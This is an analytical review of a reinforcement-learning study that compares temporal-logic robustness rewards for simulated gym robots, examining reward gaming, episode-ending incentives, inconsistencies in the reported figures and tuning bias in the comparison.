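The six robots are standard test cases from gym, a library of simulated environments. The half-cheetah and the walker are two-legged robots that move in a plane, the hopper has one leg, the ant has four, and the swimmer is a chain of three segments in a pool. The humanoid has two legs and two arms. Each formula requires the robot to reach some forward speed within a short window. All but the half-cheetah's also require a safe posture throughout another window. The last column gives the largest min-max score that the safety conditions allow.

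| Robot | Speed, at some step in the window | Safety, at every step in the window | Largest min-max score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | above 0.1 within 10 steps | none | no limit |
| Hopper | above 0.5 within 15 steps | height above 0.7, angle within 1, for 20 steps | 1 |
| Ant | above 0.2 within 5 steps | height between 0.2 and 1, for 10 steps | 0.4 |
| Walker | above 0.5 within 15 steps | height between 0.8 and 2, angle within 1, for 20 steps | 0.6 |
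| Swimmer | above 0.1 within 15 steps | three joint and body angles within 1, for 20 steps | 1 |
| Humanoid | above 0.5 within 5 steps | height between 1 and 2, for 5 steps | 0.5 |

The learning algorithm was soft actor-critic (SAC), a common choice for robots with continuous movements. At every step, monitoring software scored the most recent part of the run, and that score was the learner's reward.

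Singh and Saha then tested each controller in 100 runs with different random seeds. They measured the distance covered, the number of runs without a safety violation, and the mean margin, which is the min-max score averaged over all steps of a run. They used min-max for the margin even when the controller had trained on a different score. They also recorded motor effort and gym's default reward, which depends largely on forward speed.

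Each cell below gives the distance in metres, the mean margin, and the number of safe runs out of 100.

| Robot | Min-max | AGM | Log-sum-exp, k = 1 | Varnai and Dimarogonas, ν = 3 | SSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 308 / 7.30 / – | 406 / 10.03 / – | 112 / 4.25 / – | 471 / 10.76 / – | 542 / 12.04 / – |
| Hopper | 12.1 / 0.68 / 99 | 12.7 / 0.58 / 0 | 0.0 / −0.26 / 0 | 14.0 / 0.69 / 100 | 17.3 / 0.69 / 100 |
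| Ant | 35.0 / 0.32 / 99 | 40.0 / 0.31 / 100 | 0.3 / 0.21 / 100 | 38.6 / 0.32 / 100 | 85.0 / 0.30 / 100 |
| Walker | 8.6 / 0.71 / 99 | −0.1 / −0.37 / 0 | −0.1 / −0.14 / 0 | −4.5 / 0.33 / 94 | 18.7 / 0.59 / 100 |
| Swimmer | −1.6 / 0.37 / 100 | 0.8 / 0.00 / 100 | 0.3 / −0.06 / 100 | 0.1 / 0.07 / 3 | 7.2 / 0.37 / 99 |
| Humanoid | 6.7 / 0.28 / 99 | 18.4 / 0.24 / 100 | 2.3 / 0.09 / 100 | 7.9 / 0.28 / 100 | 26.8 / 0.27 / 100 |

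With every robot, the SSS controller went furthest, and it was safe in at least 99 runs.

The mean margin helps to distinguish gaming from failed learning. For a controller trained on min-max robustness, it is the average reward per step, which the controller was trained to maximise. If another controller has a much higher mean margin, the min-max learner failed to maximise its reward. If its mean margin is as high as any other but the robot still does badly, the problem is the reward. This check works only for the min-max controllers, because the table uses min-max robustness to calculate the mean margin for every controller, including those trained on other scores.

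### The half-cheetah's unlimited margin

The half-cheetah only has to exceed 0.1 metres per second at one step in each window, so its margin is its best speed in the window minus 0.1. The SSS controller's mean margin was 12.04, so its best speed averaged about 12.1 metres per second, more than 120 times the requirement. Even the slowest controller, trained on log-sum-exp, averaged more than 40 times the requirement. The controllers chased the margin under all five scores, as one would expect when the formula sets no upper limit on it.

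Singh and Saha count the extra speed as success because gym's description of the task is to run forward as fast as possible, but the formula does not include that aim. A designer who wanted the cheetah to keep moving at 0.1 metres per second would have got one that ran much faster with any of these rewards.

The min-max controller scored lower than the SSS controller even on min-max robustness, with a mean margin of 7.30 against 12.04, so its shorter distance points to failed learning. It also did not collect its reward through brief bursts of speed. It covered 308 metres in gym's standard 50-second run, an average of 6.2 metres per second, and its best speed per window averaged 7.4. The SSS controller had a similar gap, with an average speed of 10.8 metres per second and an average best speed per window of 12.1.

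Longer training on SSS made the half-cheetah less consistent:

| Training steps | Mean distance | Standard deviation over test runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 416 | 8 |
| 1.5 million | 432 | 146 |
| 2 million | 464 | 206 |

Singh and Saha explain that the robot now ran so fast that its front leg sometimes hit its back leg. The best runs earned a default reward above 13,000, the highest in their tests, but others went badly. The collisions are a drawback of seeking ever more speed, and a cap on the speed margin would have removed the incentive to keep going faster.

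The first row should match the SSS result in the main table, but the distance there is 542 metres. The margins reported for the longer training, between 200 and 227, are far too high for speeds but close to half the distance covered, as a runner's average position would be. The formula in this experiment may have measured position instead of speed. If it did measure speed, and the two results come from separate training runs on the same reward, chance alone can change the distance by 126 metres, which is more than the 71 metres between SSS and the next best score in the main table.

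### The swimmer that drifted backwards

The min-max swimmer comes closest to a clear case of gaming. Its mean margin of 0.37 matched the SSS swimmer's, but it ended its runs 1.59 metres behind its starting point, while the SSS swimmer finished 7.18 metres ahead.

Brief peaks of speed can explain this. The score cannot exceed the best speed in the window minus 0.1, so a mean margin of 0.37 requires best speeds that average at least 0.47 metres per second. But the min-max swimmer's average speed over gym's 40-second run was −0.04, so it must have repeatedly surged forward and then lost the ground. Singh and Saha do not describe this motion. It is an inference from their averages, but it follows from the definition of the score if their figures are right.

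The following example has the same averages. A window covers 16 steps, and the scores are for the speed requirement alone.

| Motion | Average speed | Min-max score | SSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at 0.47, then 15 steps at −0.074 | −0.04 | 0.37 | −0.13 |
| Steady swimming at 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Min-max robustness gives the surging swimmer more than four times the reward of the steady one, because it scores "eventually" by the best step alone. SSS averages the steps, so the surging swimmer's backward drift lowers its score.

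Singh and Saha treat the result as a failure to find the right control inputs, noting that the swimmer made a considerable effort and got nowhere. But its reward suggests that the learner did not fail, because a failed learner would have a low score. The AGM and log-sum-exp swimmers had such scores, hardly moving and ending with mean margins near zero. Their 100 safe runs mean little, since a swimmer that barely moves easily keeps its angles within the limits.

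Two facts weaken the case against min-max robustness. First, the SSS swimmer earned the same mean margin while moving forward, so min-max robustness did not require the backward drift. It only failed to discourage it, and a swimmer from another training run might have drifted forwards. Second, the formula is partly responsible. It requires one fast step in every 16, which a swimmer can achieve by rocking back and forth, so any sound score would have to count that as satisfying the formula. A designer could instead require the swimmer to be at least 0.06 metres further forward than it was 15 steps earlier, the distance it would cover at 0.1 metres per second.

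The walker trained on the score by Varnai and Dimarogonas also went backwards, by 4.5 metres, with a positive mean margin of 0.33. The same kind of surging could explain this. But the walker figures are less reliable, because the min-max walker has a mean margin of 0.71 under a formula that allows at most 0.6. The swimmer trained on the score by Varnai and Dimarogonas followed a U-shaped path and broke its angle limits in 97 runs. Its mean margin was only 0.07, so it would not have scored highly on min-max robustness either.

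### Why min-max prefers the slower ant

The SSS ant covered 85 metres and the min-max ant 35, yet the min-max ant had a slightly higher mean margin, 0.32 against 0.30, because of the height band. An ant in the middle of the band is 0.4 metres from either limit, so any speed above 0.6 metres per second adds nothing to the minimum. The min-max ant averaged 0.7 metres per second over its 50-second run. At that speed, its reward depended on keeping its body near the middle of the band, and a two-centimetre gain in height margin counted for more than an extra 50 metres of distance.

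The humanoid shows the same pattern. A controller that walked 6.7 metres had a mean margin of 0.28, and one that walked 26.8 metres had a mean margin of 0.27. The slower humanoid averaged 0.44 metres per second over 15 seconds, less than the 0.5 in its formula. It could still satisfy the formula because it needed to exceed 0.5 at just one step in six, and its mean margin implies that its best speeds averaged at least 0.78 metres per second.

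By the test above, the min-max learner succeeded with both robots, since no other controller earned a higher min-max score. Whether the result counts as gaming depends on what the designer wanted. An ant that walks at 0.7 metres per second does more than the formula requires. It falls short only of gym's aim of walking as fast as possible, which is not in the formula. On the hopper, the min-max controller's margin of 0.68 was practically equal to the best, and it covered 12.1 metres in 8 seconds, three times the required speed.

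SSS gives the ant a much stronger incentive to move fast. With the height margins in the middle of their range, the SSS score keeps rising until the ant reaches about 2.4 metres per second, four times the speed at which the min-max score stops rising. The ant trained with SSS averaged 1.7 metres per second. So part of the difference in distance comes from SSS continuing to reward extra margin. This looks like an advantage when speed is desirable, but it would be margin-chasing in a task where 0.2 metres per second is enough.

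AGM robustness puts no such limit on the reward for speed, yet the AGM ant averaged only 0.8 metres per second, so incentives do not fully explain the results.

### Falls under AGM and log-sum-exp

AGM robustness had its worst results on the hopper and the walker, which broke their safety requirements in all 100 runs. Gym's default reward for both robots is roughly the forward speed at each step, plus 1 for every step until the robot falls. For the three hopper controllers that nearly always stayed up, this sum matches the reported totals to within 1%. For the AGM hopper, it implies that a typical run lasted about 600 of the 1,000 steps, at an average of 2.6 metres per second, compared with 2.2 for the SSS hopper. The AGM hopper had learned to hop fast but not to stay upright, whereas the AGM walker's runs ended after about seven steps.

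The hopper's behaviour fits the compensation that AGM allows, in which extra speed makes up for a poor safety margin, but does not prove that this happened. A fall ends the episode, so the AGM hopper lost the rewards of the remaining 400 steps, and a controller that was simply unstable would look the same. Its mean margin was still 0.58 because the average includes the many good steps before each fall, so a positive mean margin does not show whether a run was safe.

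The log-sum-exp controllers did poorly on every robot, and the choice of k = 1 is a likely reason. For a hopper standing upright with margins of 0.5 for height and 0.9 for angle, "always" over 21 steps subtracts the logarithm of 21, about 3, so the whole formula scores −3.06. Speeding up from 0 to 1 metre per second raises that score by only 0.003. The hopper therefore loses about 3 points at every step, and almost the only way it can stop the losses is to fall over, which ends the episode. The log-sum-exp hopper's runs lasted about 30 steps.

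If this is what happened, the learner was exploiting its reward, although the result looks like a failure to learn. But there is also evidence against this explanation. The humanoid trained with log-sum-exp stayed up for nearly the whole run, even though its reward should also have been negative. And Singh and Saha plot a log-sum-exp value of −0.03 for a hopper at its starting position, which does not match their printed formula, so their software may have calculated something else.

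Their experiment with different speed thresholds points to the same problem in SSS. They trained the hopper with the requirement set at 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2. The starting scores below use the margins they give for a hopper at its first step, and combine height and angle first, as the formula does. (The figure of +0.13 given earlier for this state treated all three conditions as a single "and".)

| Threshold | SSS at the start | Distance | Safe runs | Motor effort |
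|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.24 | 15.9 | 100 | 1,141 |
| 0.5 | −0.08 | 20.7 | 100 | 1,519 |
| 1 | −0.54 | 0.0 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | −1.59 | 0.0 | 0 | 17 |

Singh and Saha attribute the failures to the stricter requirement, which they think makes the hopper jump forward so fast that it falls. But the hopper trained with a threshold of 0.5 averaged 2.6 metres per second, above both of the higher thresholds, so it was capable of the task. The failed hoppers hardly used their motors and went nowhere, and their runs ended after five or six steps.

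An incentive to end the episode fits these results better. With a threshold of 0.5, a hopper has to reach only about 0.16 metres per second for its reward to turn positive. With a threshold of 1 it needs about 0.66, and with 2 about 1.66. Below that speed, every extra step lowers its total reward. Singh and Saha argue that a learner does not need the sign of the score, but their own experiment suggests that the sign can matter a great deal where falling ends the episode. The min-max hopper learned to stay up even though its robustness also began below zero, at −0.44, so a negative start does not make failure certain.

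### How far to trust the comparison

The winning score is Singh and Saha's own, and they tuned it on the tasks in the comparison. They first tested its two constants on the hopper. The journal version varies them on all six robots, and distance was generally greatest at the values they chose. The other scores kept fixed settings from earlier papers. For log-sum-exp they cite Li and colleagues, but the trajectories in that 2017 paper come from k = 9, and larger values of k did better there. A tuned log-sum-exp reward might have done much better than the one in the table.

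The measures also favour a reward that encourages speed. Distance and gym's default reward both rise with speed, so they largely measure the same thing. Judged only by their formulas, the SSS and min-max controllers differ little on the hopper, the ant, the humanoid and the swimmer. The two swimmers had the same mean margin, and the min-max swimmer was safe in 100 runs and the SSS swimmer in 99, so SSS did better there only in forward progress.

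The 100 seeds vary the test runs, and the results appear to come from a single trained controller for each robot and score. The paper's small standard deviations therefore measure how consistently one controller performed, not how much the result would change if it were retrained.

Some of Singh and Saha's statements conflict with their own results. They write that only SSS produced useful controllers for the hopper and the humanoid, but the hoppers trained on min-max and on the score by Varnai and Dimarogonas each moved more than 12 metres and were safe in at least 99 runs, and the AGM humanoid walked 18.4 metres without a violation. They also write that SSS had the highest mean margin on every robot except the ant and the humanoid, but the reported mean margin for the min-max walker, the impossible 0.71, is higher than the SSS walker's.

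Even so, SSS came first in distance on all six robots. If the five scores were equally good, SSS would do this by chance about once in 15,600 such comparisons. Tuning makes the result less surprising, but luck doesn't convincingly explain gaps as large as those on the ant, the walker and the swimmer. SSS, as tuned, plausibly trains robots to move faster on tasks of this kind.

Why it does so is less clear. Singh and Saha credit its combination of smoothness and shadow-lifting. But log-sum-exp did worst, and it also has both properties by the stricter analysis given earlier. AGM and the score by Varnai and Dimarogonas are shadow-lifting, and each beat min-max on some robots and lost badly on others. Two simpler candidates are the averaging of speed over time, which explains the swimmer's result, and the continued reward for extra speed, which explains part of the ant's. Training a controller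 on the plain mean would have helped to separate these effects, but Singh and Saha did not do this.

### Older comparisons with hand-written rewards

Before researchers compared robustness scores with each other, they compared min-max robustness with handwritten rewards. These early studies are now mainly of historical interest, but they show why min-max robustness was attractive.

In their 2016 experiments with a simulated arm and a toast-placing robot, Li and colleagues also trained on the hand-written rewards with a version of the algorithm that used their values at every step. This advantage brought only a minor improvement. The physical robot learned from 80 rounds of ten attempts, each about six seconds long, or roughly 80 minutes of movement. That was too few attempts to search systematically for good weights in the hand-written reward, so the researchers adjusted them by hand. Poor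 weights may therefore explain why that reward did not teach the robot when to open its gripper. The researchers did not report whether the robot scored well on that reward, so readers cannot tell whether it exploited the reward or failed to learn.

Li and colleagues also saw a benefit in what later authors called masking. They argued that because the minimum depends only on the lowest-scoring condition, the learner concentrates on whatever currently holds the task back. A weighted sum keeps penalising the robot for being near the toaster even when there is no danger of contact. The argument is reasonable when one condition is clearly the worst and all conditions use comparable scales. It is weaker when several conditions tie, or when the lowest one has already reached its maximum, as the ant's height had.

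In 2017, Li and colleagues compared a smoothed min-max reward with the exact one on a simulated car. The two did about equally well when the car had to reach one goal and avoid an obstacle. When it had to visit three goals in order, the smoothed version learned faster and ended with a better policy. But the two versions used different learning algorithms, because the one paired with the smoothed reward needs a slope it can follow, which the exact reward doesn't provide. The result is therefore only weak evidence about the effect of the reward apart from the algorithm.

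The slow drift that Balakrishnan and Deshmukh reported in their cart-and-pole task is a case of gaming a hand-written reward. They argued that tightening the reward's limits on position and angle would leave too few states with a positive reward and lengthen the training. A designer who uses a pass/fail reward therefore has to choose between loose limits, which a learner can exploit, and strict ones, under which it may fail to learn. They intended their temporal formula to avoid this choice by letting the cart move faster at first, as long as it slowed down later.
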